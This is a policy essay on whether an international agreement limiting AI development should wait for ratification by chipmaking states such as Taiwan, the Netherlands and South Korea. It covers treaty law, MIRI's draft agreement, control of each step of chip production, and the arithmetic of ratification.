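# Requiring chipmaking states to ratify before an AI agreement takes effect

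## Entry into force and the proposals for an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), but no such agreement exists. Some of the proposals work by controlling chips. The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised processors, and the factories, machines and components needed to make those processors are concentrated in a few places, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States. A treaty's *entry into force* is the moment it becomes legally binding on the states that have accepted it. Negotiators of an AI agreement will have to decide when this happens, and one option is to wait until the chipmaking states have joined. The clause that sets the conditions for entry into force usually appears near the end of a treaty and looks procedural, but it can determine whether the rest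 of the treaty ever applies.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules for joining a treaty. A state normally joins in two steps. A representative signs the text, and later, usually after a parliament has approved it, the government *ratifies* it, formally declaring to other states that it consents to be bound. A signature alone binds the state only if the negotiators intended it to. A state that never signed can often *accede* instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms*.

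The government then delivers its document of ratification to the *depositary*, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The Secretary-General of the United Nations is the depositary for more than 500 treaties. A state's consent normally takes effect when it delivers this document, so a parliamentary vote alone does not count towards the treaty's entry into force.

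Under Article 24 of the convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that the negotiating states have agreed. If they have not agreed on this, it enters into force once all of them have consented to be bound. A negotiating state is any state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, notes that this fallback has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. A state that consents after the treaty has entered into force normally becomes a party on the date of its consent. Until a treaty enters into force, it has, strictly speaking, no parties, only states that have consented to be bound.

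Before the agreement enters into force, Article 18 requires a state that has signed it to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, until that state makes clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty, but only while entry into force "is not unduly delayed". For an agreement on chips, this might rule out rushing a year's output of AI processors to a buyer who intends to stay outside the agreement, though lawyers could dispute that. It would not oblige anyone to register a data centre or admit an inspector. If the conditions for entry into force make one state's ratification indispensable and that state delays for years, the states that have already ratified may be free of even this limited duty.

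Article 25 gives negotiators a firmer way to fill the gap by allowing a treaty, or part of one, to apply provisionally before it enters into force. Willing states could begin registering chips while a slower parliament was still debating. The weakness is that any state can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless the states have agreed otherwise.

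The most important rule for chips is Article 34, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a *third state*, meaning a state that is not a party, without that state's consent. Under Article 35, the third state must expressly accept an obligation in writing. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on chips, are made only by ASML, a Dutch company. If the United States and China agreed to stop all sales of these machines, the Netherlands would have no duty under that agreement to stop shipments. The two countries could still press the Dutch government in other ways.

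### Three kinds of condition

Most treaties take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 needed forty ratifications and the statute of the International Criminal Court sixty, while a 1956 convention against slavery needed only two. A high number ensures broad acceptance but doesn't ensure that any particular state has ratified. A treaty that needed forty ratifications could take effect without one from any state that has a chip factory.

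Other treaties require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of some quantity. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) required ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised states responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. For the International Copper Study Group, a body of copper-trading states, the required share was 80 per cent of trade in copper. When the quantity is output, exports or capacity, the requirement is a *production-share condition*. It needs a *reference year*, whose figures determine each state's share.

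The data used to calculate a ratification threshold need as much care as the percentage. The Kyoto Protocol based the calculation on emissions data that governments had communicated by the date of adoption, so everyone could work out the shares in advance. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) required ratifications representing two thirds of "estimated global consumption" in 1986, but nobody had defined the estimate. The Secretary-General announced the protocol's entry into force only after information from the parties confirmed that the ratifications exceeded the required figure. A depositary could face a much worse version of this problem if the condition were based on "advanced chip capacity".

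A share condition can make one state's ratification indispensable without naming that state. This happens whenever the state's share is larger than 100 per cent minus the threshold. If the threshold is 80 per cent, for example, any state with more than 20 per cent can prevent the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying, because the other states together hold less than 80 per cent.

Negotiators can also name or list specific states and provide that the treaty cannot take effect until all of them have ratified it. Each such state is a *required party*. The standard example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which lists 44. According to the United Nations handbook, drafters in disarmament and environmental law insist on particular categories of states because they want those with large interests in the subject, the main funders and those crucial to implementation to join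 from the outset. The handbook adds that this normally delays entry into force.

Existing clauses often combine these elements, and one resembles a supply-chain requirement. A 1991 European agreement on combined transport (freight that travels by more than one means, such as rail and road) needed eight ratifications and a continuous transport line through at least four of the ratifying states. Without the second condition, the agreement could have taken effect among scattered states with no such line connecting them. An AI agreement could include a similar test, met once the ratifying states together cover specified steps of chip production.

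Whatever the condition for entry into force, drafters usually add a waiting period of thirty days to twelve months after it is met so that governments can pass the necessary laws. Domestic preparation is therefore a weak reason to postpone ratification.

### Why the drafts go through hardware

One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that considers artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks) a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI development before it reaches superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, the proposal works through hardware because software is much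 harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas the chips that train AI pass through a few bottlenecks. The American company NVIDIA designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on ASML's machines. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that sits beside the processor.

Chips are also hard to hide in bulk. A single NVIDIA H100, the AI processor that the draft uses as its unit, draws about 700 watts, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, and that hardware limits become less effective as AI methods improve, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. The case for hardware limits, and with it the draft, depends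 on frontier AI continuing to need large clusters.

The proposed agreement's central rule would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. To make these limits enforceable, members would move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so an owner who stays within that size could hardly break the ban by accident.

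Under the draft's Article VI, monitoring would begin with the fabrication of processors and memory and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Production would halt wherever monitoring was not feasible. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Even a sale of equipment between members would need the consent of both the United States and China as long as they alone made up the Executive Council, the coalition's governing body. These duties would fall heavily on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, the states among them would have none of these duties until they consented.

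### The missing trigger

Several of the draft's provisions depend on the date of entry into force, but no article sets that date or the event that triggers it. Members have 120 days from that date to find and consolidate their chip clusters and to submit a register of them. The first review conference follows after three years. Any further training of a model that already existed on that date falls under a stricter ceiling of 10²³ operations.

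The gap is older than the 2025 text. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It contains the same 120-day deadlines and has no article on signature, ratification, a depositary or a trigger for entry into force. In the November 2025 version, Scher and colleagues replaced the fifteen-seat council with one that initially consists of the United States and China, but they did not add the missing clause. The May 2026 summary covers all fifteen articles and mentions no such clause. This looks more like an omission than a decision. The web version describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law" and says they expect real negotiators to rewrite the text.

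If negotiators adopted the draft as it stands, the fallback in Article 24 would apply, and the required ratifications would depend on which states had negotiated the agreement rather than on which states it needs. If only the United States and China had negotiated it, their two ratifications would bring it into force, and the 120 days would begin to run while the Netherlands and South Korea had no obligations. If twenty states had negotiated it, all twenty would have to ratify, including those with no chip industry.

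MIRI's texts discuss states with a hold on the supply chain in connection with the Executive Council rather than entry into force. Scher and colleagues anticipate that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the council, and add that keeping it small keeps the agreement flexible. They decline to settle its membership in advance and suggest a side arrangement for Taiwan. The summary is less favorable to expansion, describing a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two powers. It names TSMC and ASML as bottlenecks but gives their home governments no special role. A council seat would give a state a say in how the agreement runs, but not the say that a required party has in whether it takes effect.

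Scher and colleagues respond to the worry that chipmaking states might stay out by arguing that a coalition including both the United States and China could probably attract nearly everyone else. That may be right, but it is a forecast about influence, and the entry-into-force clause matters most if the forecast is wrong.

### An AI treaty that ignores chips

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, already has a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and Japan, and one ratification, by the European Union on 15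 May 2026. The database showed no date of entry into force. The European Union's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three required from member states, because the European Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe.

Andorra, Iceland, Moldova and San Marino have all signed. If those four ratified, the convention would take effect regardless of what the United States and Japan did. That is not a problem here, because each party applies the convention's principles to AI within its own jurisdiction. Norway can protect people in Norway without the cooperation of chipmakers in Taiwan. The European Union has declared that it will apply the principles to private companies through its AI Act.

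A treaty that works through hardware depends on the chipmaking states, but that alone doesn't mean they must ratify before it takes effect. An agreement could start between the United States and China, limit training in both countries at once, and recruit the Netherlands a year later, even if it needed Dutch participation to work in the long run. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt confined to the two powers would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. That is far too short for their purposes, but it leaves some time to bring in other states. Making a chipmaking state a required party is justified only if the agreement would do better by waiting for that state's ratification, which may never come, than by starting without it.

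## Which states control chipmaking, and what control means

Negotiators who wanted an agreement to wait for the chipmaking states would first have to decide which states those are. Few suppliers make AI hardware, which is why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that inspectors track chips and their supply chain instead of hunting for hidden data centres. The list of states may be longer than the number of suppliers suggests, because even a narrow supply chain crosses many borders. A state with a large market share also cannot always stop production.

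### From design to server

NVIDIA's Rubin, one of the newest AI accelerators (processors built for AI calculations), combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). NVIDIA designs it in California and owns no chip factory. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of a circuit into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Three suppliers dominate the EDA market: Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but grew out of an Oregon company.

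A chip factory then prints the layout onto silicon wafers, one layer at a time. For each layer, workers and machines deposit a material, coat the wafer with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist, project the pattern onto it, develop the exposed resist and etch away the material that the remaining resist does not protect. According to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*, the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML, based in Veldhoven, is the only company that makes EUV machines, so the Dutch share of EUV machine production is 100 per cent. ASML sold 48 of them in 2025, along with 279 machines that use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology, according to its *Financial performance*. In DUV, it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan.

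TSMC makes Rubin's processor dies in Taiwan on its 3-nanometre process. The number is a generation name, and smaller means newer. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share of foundry revenue at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for SMIC, China's largest foundry. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* put TSMC's share at 73 per cent one quarter earlier.

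The two firms agree, but their figure is a poor guide to who makes AI chips. It covers every generation of chip, including the cheap ones in cars and appliances, and it credits TSMC with revenue from all its plants, whatever country they are in. Even within TSMC, 2- and 3-nanometre wafers brought in only 41 per cent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Adding the 5-nanometre generation raises this to 69 per cent, and adding 7-nanometre raises it to 79 per cent, as 박 reported in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Drafters who use the term "leading-edge" in a treaty have to choose which generation it starts with. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, the place where advanced logic chips are physically made, and puts Taiwan's share at about 90 per cent. That figure is rounded, and it is close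 to the one industry studies were already giving in 2021.

Rubin's memory, HBM, comes from different companies. Two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the total is 101 because of rounding), according to Counterpoint figures in the iNews24 article *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Samsung's share had risen twelve points from the previous quarter.

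Analysts disagree about what happened next. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). The estimate is indirect, because Bernstein based it on export statistics for the Korean provinces where each firm produces. The bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will ship 41 per cent of HBM in 2027 and SK hynix 39 per cent, measured in bits.

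Which firm leads hardly matters for a treaty, because both are Korean. The lead can change within months while Korea's position stays almost the same. The two firms' combined share of HBM revenue was 79 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, 79 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 83 per cent in the second. UBS forecasts a combined share of 80 per cent in 2027, measured in bits.

The choice of product and unit matters. HBM is a special form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and the two Korean firms had only about 67 per cent of total DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint's figures, reported in iFeng's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), and TrendForce's, reported in 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026), agree on this share to within a percentage point. DRAM revenue that quarter was nearly five times its level of a year before, but iFeng reports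 that shipments, measured in bits, grew by only about 4 per cent, so almost all the rest of the increase came from higher prices. A treaty concerned with how many accelerators the world can build would do better to count bits or wafers than revenue.

In the next step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base that carries signals between them. It does most of this in Taiwan. ASE, also Taiwanese, and the American firms Amkor and Intel have packaging capacity too, some of it in South Korea and Malaysia. Malaysia took 22 per cent of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, according to 권. Some of this work may therefore be spreading, though customs data don't show what happens to goods after they arrive. Finally, Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the packaged accelerators into servers at plants in Taiwan,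 Mexico, the United States and elsewhere.

### Three tests

A state can matter to the chipmaking supply chain in several ways, and an entry-into-force clause needs to define control strictly enough to exclude most of them. Control over a production step has three parts.

- Share: the state's producers account for so much of the step's output that others could not cover the loss from spare capacity.
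- Replacement time: rivals would need years to build a substitute. Scher and colleagues thought a halt confined to the United States and China might hold for a couple of years, so a step that rivals could rebuild in less time than that adds little.
- Legal power: the government can lawfully order supply to stop and can enforce the order.

A chokepoint state meets all three conditions at the same step. The Netherlands meets them for EUV machines. It is the only producer, no rival is close, and its government has withheld export licences for China since 2019. Taiwan meets them for leading-edge logic. According to TrendForce, TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre lines had no spare capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Taiwan's government began requiring licences for sales to the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei in June 2025. South Korea meets them for HBM.

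Other states have some of the three parts of control but not all of them. Taiwanese firms assemble a large share of AI servers, but the work needs no secret process, and competitors could take it over within about a year. Qatar supplies 34 per cent of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and the war in Iran forced it to halt production in 2026. Although the halt was caused by war rather than an export ban, it still tests how much control that share gives Qatar. Executives complained of shortages by March, but TSMC still reported a record profit for the third quarter. Other producers, recycling and stocks seem to have provided enough helium, at least for the customer best able to pay.

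China's position in gallium and germanium is a harder case. On present evidence, China can raise the cost of chipmaking by restricting these minerals but can't stop production. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese companies supply almost all of both, and Beijing has restricted their export, so China has the market share and the legal power to limit supply. Yet Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, and Taiwan's output of AI chips grew during that period and has kept growing since. An AI processor is mostly silicon and needs only traces of germanium, while gallium goes mainly into the power and optical components around it. Such small quantities are easy to stockpile or buy through third countries. A complete, well-enforced cut-off hasn't happened yet and might still hurt.

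How quickly a supply stoppage takes effect also varies, and has little to do with how long the supply would take to replace. A factory cut off from photoresist would stop within months, because the liquid does not keep for long, but one that could buy no more EUV machines would go on printing chips with those it has. The Netherlands also has some control over installed machines, because their output would gradually fall without ASML's spare parts and engineers. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading them. But a treaty that could only ban new machines would not reduce existing capacity for years.

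Chipmakers can also print fine features without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines, though this costs more and produces more defects. SMIC has made advanced chips this way. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that 33 per cent of the systems ASML sold in 2025 went to China, as did 41 per cent in 2024, so China already has a good deal of DUV equipment that no new export ban could reach. The Dutch monopoly on EUV machines therefore gives the Netherlands less control over AI chips than over the machines themselves. A treaty meant to stop an outsider from making moderately advanced chips would also need to cover DUV equipment, which would require Japan's participation.

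### Territory, headquarters and technology

More than one government may have legal power over the same plant. The state where the plant stands can send inspectors, seize goods and refuse export licences. The state where the owner has its headquarters can give orders to the company's directors, wherever its factories are. A state whose technology went into the product may claim authority over goods made abroad, as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. Claims based on technology are the most contested of the three, and those based on territory are the least contested.

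TSMC's site in Arizona falls under all three. According to the Stimson Center, one of its six planned factories was running as of May 2026. American law governs who may enter that factory and where its chips may go. TSMC's headquarters, main research laboratories and most of its experienced engineers are in Taiwan, whose government could restrict the transfer of newer processes. The United States could therefore stop or monitor the plant on its own authority, but keeping it competitive depends on Taiwan. The factory makes 4-nanometre-generation chips, so it could not make Rubin's processor dies. When NVIDIA announced the first wafer of its previous accelerator from Arizona in October 2025, the wafer still needed packaging in Taiwan. A treaty should count Arizona's output as American, but for now doing so changes the totals very little.

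Micron is the reverse case, because it has its headquarters in Idaho but makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. If a treaty credited output to the owner's home state, the United States would have had 21 per cent of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 18 per cent in the second. Under an 80 per cent threshold, it would have held a veto in the first quarter and lost it in the second, although no factory had moved. If the treaty credited output to the country where it was made, Taiwan and Japan would divide that share and the United States would have almost none of it.

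Place of production is the better test of control for an agreement that relies on inspection. MIRI's draft would begin monitoring when processors and memory are fabricated, and only the host state can admit inspectors to a factory. The state where a company is headquartered can order it to stop selling, which is useful in an emergency, but can't give foreign officials the right to enter a factory in Hiroshima or Taichung. The memory may also have crossed a border before packaging. Each HBM4 stack sits on a logic chip called a base die. Samsung makes its own in its Korean foundry business, but SK hynix relies on TSMC, so South Korea's apparent control of the newest HBM depends partly on a component from Taiwan.

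### Suppliers behind the suppliers

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin. The German company Trumpf builds the laser. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, develops the light source in which the laser strikes the tin. Mirrors that Carl Zeiss SMT polishes in southern Germany then direct the light. Nobody else can supply these mirrors, and ASML would need many years to develop another source. Measured by market share and the time needed to replace its suppliers, Germany's position is as strong as that of the Netherlands.

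Germany's legal power is weaker. European Union law lets most sensitive goods move between member states without a licence, and the exceptions for security are narrow, so the German government could not easily stop Zeiss from delivering to ASML in the Netherlands. A treaty would gain little from such a power anyway, because mirrors and lasers cannot print chips until they are built into a machine, and the Dutch government already controls the only factory that does this. Germany would become important if the treaty's members wanted to keep building EUV machines for themselves and Germany refused to cooperate, since a coalition needs every step to continue production but can stop it by controlling one step that has no substitute. The United States is better placed than Germany because light-source components are exported from California, and the US government can refuse to license them.

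Japan's control over chipmaking comes from many products. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are among the Japanese firms that supply most of the world's advanced photoresist. Every EUV layer also requires a machine that coats the wafer with resist before exposure and develops it afterwards, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all of these machines. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept their lines running, and Samsung reportedly bought EUV resist from a joint venture that JSR had in Belgium. The episode shows that a rule based on territory may not cut off supply when the company also produces abroad. It does not prove that Korea could have done without Japanese supplies, because Tokyo was delaying shipments rather than banning them. Japan's position is stronger in coating machines,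 which are bulky, few in number and hard to qualify for production.

The United States has little leading-edge fabrication but plays a role in almost every step of chipmaking. Besides chip design and the EUV light source, American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. US control is least secure over design software. The US government has the legal power to block its sale to China, and did so for some weeks in 2025. But customers who already have the software can keep using it for a while, with or without a valid licence, and inspectors can't count copies the way they could count machines. A blocked customer loses updates and the libraries for each new manufacturing process, which matters most for future generations of chips.

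China's chip industry does not make it a chokepoint state, because hardly anyone outside China depends on Chinese AI chips, but it does affect how much control other states have. Yicai's *机构：新一代HBM价格将持续上涨 存储供应商四季度营收有望创新纪录* (2026) reports that the memory maker CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue from 5 to 9 per cent in a year, and Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, puts the Chinese state's chip investment fund at close to $100 billion. The time needed to replace a lost supplier at any step therefore depends on who is replacing it. China, with SMIC, CXMT and thousands of DUV-trained engineers, could do so sooner than a Gulf state with money and no factories. Control of each step gives an agreement more leverage if China joins than if it stays out, because the remaining outsiders would take longer to replace a supplier.

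### How long replacement would take

There has been no direct test of how long a new supplier would need, so estimates have to start from how long the present suppliers took. ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013, after many years of earlier prototypes, and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Fouquet has an incentive to reassure shareholders, and his remark about motivation is hard to reconcile with the size of China's subsidies. Still, nobody has shown a competing machine in commercial production.

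Even the incumbents expand slowly. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. Both increases together would add about 69 per cent in two years, at a company that already has a finished design and a trained workforce. *ASML posts record sales* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ASML has warned it can't keep up with demand from AI. TSMC, which makes logic chips, announced its Arizona project in 2020 and had one factory running there six years later. Counterpoint expects most of the major new memory factories to start producing only in 2028. If South Korea's memory output disappeared, Micron would have to grow more than fivefold to fill the gap. Japan's effort to build a supply of rare earths without China has taken 15 years, according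 to the Stimson Center.

These precedents support only rough ranges. The table estimates how long a well-funded group of states would need to restore most of the lost output without the present supplier's help. These estimates may be too long if AI speeds up engineering as much as its developers expect. "Disputed" marks entries where the evidence conflicts or where the answer depends on how a treaty assigns output to states.

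| Step | States | Degree of control | Estimated replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | Strong over new releases, weak over installed copies | 5–10 years (disputed) |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Complete over new machines, partial over installed ones | About 10 years (disputed: China may be faster) |
| EUV mirrors and lasers | Germany | No other supplier, but limited legal power within the EU (disputed) | About 10 years |
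| EUV light sources | United States | Strong | 5–10 years |
| DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | Strong if both act together; many machines already in China | 3–7 years (disputed) |
| Deposition, etching and inspection machines | United States, Japan | Strong if both act together | 3–7 years (disputed) |
| Photoresist | Japan | Strong, with some production abroad | 2–5 years (disputed) |
| Coating and developing machines | Japan | Strong | 5 years or more |
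| Leading-edge logic | Taiwan | Strong: about 90% of advanced logic chips, by place of production | 5–10 years |
| HBM from SK hynix and Samsung | South Korea | Strong: 83% of HBM revenue, though SK hynix needs base dies from Taiwan | 3–6 years |
| HBM from Micron | Taiwan and Japan by territory, United States by headquarters | Partial: 18% of HBM revenue (disputed) | 2–4 years |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Strong at present | 2–4 years |
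| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, United States and others | Weak | About 1 year |
| Gallium and germanium | China | Large share, but little proven effect on AI chips (disputed) | 3–15 years (disputed) |

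## The case for requiring these states to ratify, and the veto it gives them

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea each control a step of chipmaking that other states would need years to rebuild, and Japan and the United States hold strong positions in several more. The argument for making an AI agreement wait until these states ratify has four premises:

1. Limits on AI development work only if inspectors can track newly made chips.
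2. Inspectors can track new chips only with the legal cooperation of the states where companies make them.
3. That cooperation is reliable only if international law binds the state to it.
4. No state should accept limits on its own AI development until that cooperation is secure.

If all four are true, the agreement should not take effect before the chipmaking states have ratified it.

### Testing the premises

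Scher and colleagues accept the objection that controls on new chips leave out the many that already exist. They note that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a hidden stock does not become safer as the world's total grows. Better algorithms can also make a small stock more dangerous without much warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of ordinary progress in one step. Their draft therefore has intelligence agencies and police search for existing chips.

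Tracking new chips is still necessary, because otherwise any hidden stock could be replenished. In a post on states that stay outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that chips break down and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink if it couldn't buy more. That would take years, but the search for old chips could begin at once in the United States and China, without waiting for a vote in the Netherlands or South Korea.

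Companies could supply only part of the tracking by contract. NVIDIA could require TSMC to report every wafer it makes for NVIDIA, and require buyers to register every processor. This would be quick, and no parliament would have to approve it. But TSMC also makes chips for other designers, and a contract can neither admit inspectors without the host government's consent nor make smuggling a crime. Scher and colleagues raise a similar problem with asking owners to submit their chips voluntarily. Some would refuse, and China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

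Domestic law is a better substitute for ratification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Participating states would track advanced chips through domestic policies and export large quantities only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. A chipmaking state could pass such laws before it ratified anything. The premise about legal cooperation therefore still holds, but ratification is only one way to get that cooperation.

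It is less clear whether the cooperation has to be binding. The Netherlands has withheld EUV machines from China since 2019 without any AI treaty, a longer period of restraint than many treaties have achieved. However, that policy is aimed at China. If China halted its own training runs, it would want to know that TSMC was not supplying a secret American cluster, and a Taiwanese export law would give it no right to check or complain. Treaty obligations can end too. Scher and colleagues' draft lets members withdraw, though a departing state would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. A binding commitment therefore can't guarantee cooperation, but it is still worth having because it makes defection slower and more visible.

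The claim that nobody should accept limits early is the weakest of the four. Supporters of a quick start say that suppliers can join later, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that partial adoption is not a "deal-breaker". It expects the founding members to pay for most of the early monitoring and to attract others by offering access to supervised computing. But in the same post, the team calls Taiwan and the Netherlands crucial links, and its claim that outsiders could not make state-of-the-art hardware assumes a coalition of China, the United States "and their close allies". So the case for starting before everyone has joined depends on most of the suppliers already being in.

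The best reason to wait is that an early start could divert chips from countries with inspectors to countries without them. If American and Chinese companies stopped ordering from TSMC's fully booked lines while Taiwan remained outside the agreement, TSMC could sell the freed capacity to buyers elsewhere, perhaps at lower prices.

Yet while the agreement waits, American and Chinese developers keep buying chips and nobody faces any limit. Diversion would be worse than that only if the new buyers could put the chips to dangerous use before Taiwan joined, and most would first need engineers, power and data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer would take a couple of years to catch up, which suggests that the agreement could tolerably run without Taiwan only for a short time. The agreement could limit that time by lapsing unless the suppliers joined within, say, eighteen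 months. The suppliers would still have a veto, but the agreement would already be in operation when they used it.

### What a required party can do with its veto

A state that must ratify before anyone else is bound can delay, or ask for concessions in return for ratifying. South Korea might want compensation for lost memory sales, and Japan a seat on the Executive Council. Such demands can be fair, because the losses would be real, but they need not match the losses. How much a state can demand depends on how badly the others want the agreement. It can also demand more as others ratify, until its own ratification is the only one missing, so every required party has a reason to go last.

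A government can also withhold ratification to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. Japan's 2019 photoresist controls came during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, although Japan denied that the two were connected. If both countries had to ratify the agreement, either could hold it up over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Requiring five particular states to ratify also gives outside powers leverage, because an opponent can block the treaty by keeping just one of them from ratifying. It would have to hold back many more states if any forty ratifications were enough. The opponent can choose the required state that depends most on trade with it or has the most fragile governing coalition. A chip company with enough influence in its own country's parliament could also block the treaty this way.

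### The arithmetic

Suppose five states must ratify and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so before some deadline. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five ratify is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. If each state's chance is 80 per cent, the overall chance is 33 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each state would need to be about 98 per cent likely to ratify.

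Governments' decisions to ratify are not independent, because governments watch one another and the same event, such as an AI disaster or a change of president in Washington, can sway several of them at once. Each state's odds therefore limit the chance that all five ratify but don't determine it. That chance is highest if any failures to ratify all happen together, and lowest if they never coincide.

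| Chance for each state | All five, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% | 80% |

For allies, the chance that all five ratify probably lies between the figure for independent decisions and the highest figure. For example, each state might be 98 per cent likely to ratify if Washington firmly backs the agreement and only 58 per cent likely if it does not. If the chance of firm backing is 80 per cent, each state's overall chance is still 90 per cent, but the chance that all five ratify rises from 59 to 74 per cent. The drawback is that failures to ratify would tend to happen together, and a concession to one government would not fix them.

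Correlation between states' decisions can also work against the agreement. If two rivals each refuse to ratify before the other, neither will join, even if both want the agreement. If both do want it, they can solve this by depositing their ratifications on the same day.

### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Diplomats negotiated it between 1994 and 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Johnson (2009), an observer who reported on the talks from Geneva, finds in the history *Unfinished Business* that delegates paid little attention to entry into force until the final months. Many wanted the treaty to take effect after a set number of ratifications, with proposals ranging from 30 to 65. China, Russia and the United Kingdom insisted that eight particular states ratify first: the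 five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (themselves, France and the United States) plus India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear capabilities and had stayed outside the NPT. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a simple count would not guarantee that any of the states that mattered would join. The case for requiring chipmaking states to ratify an AI agreement rests on the same worry.

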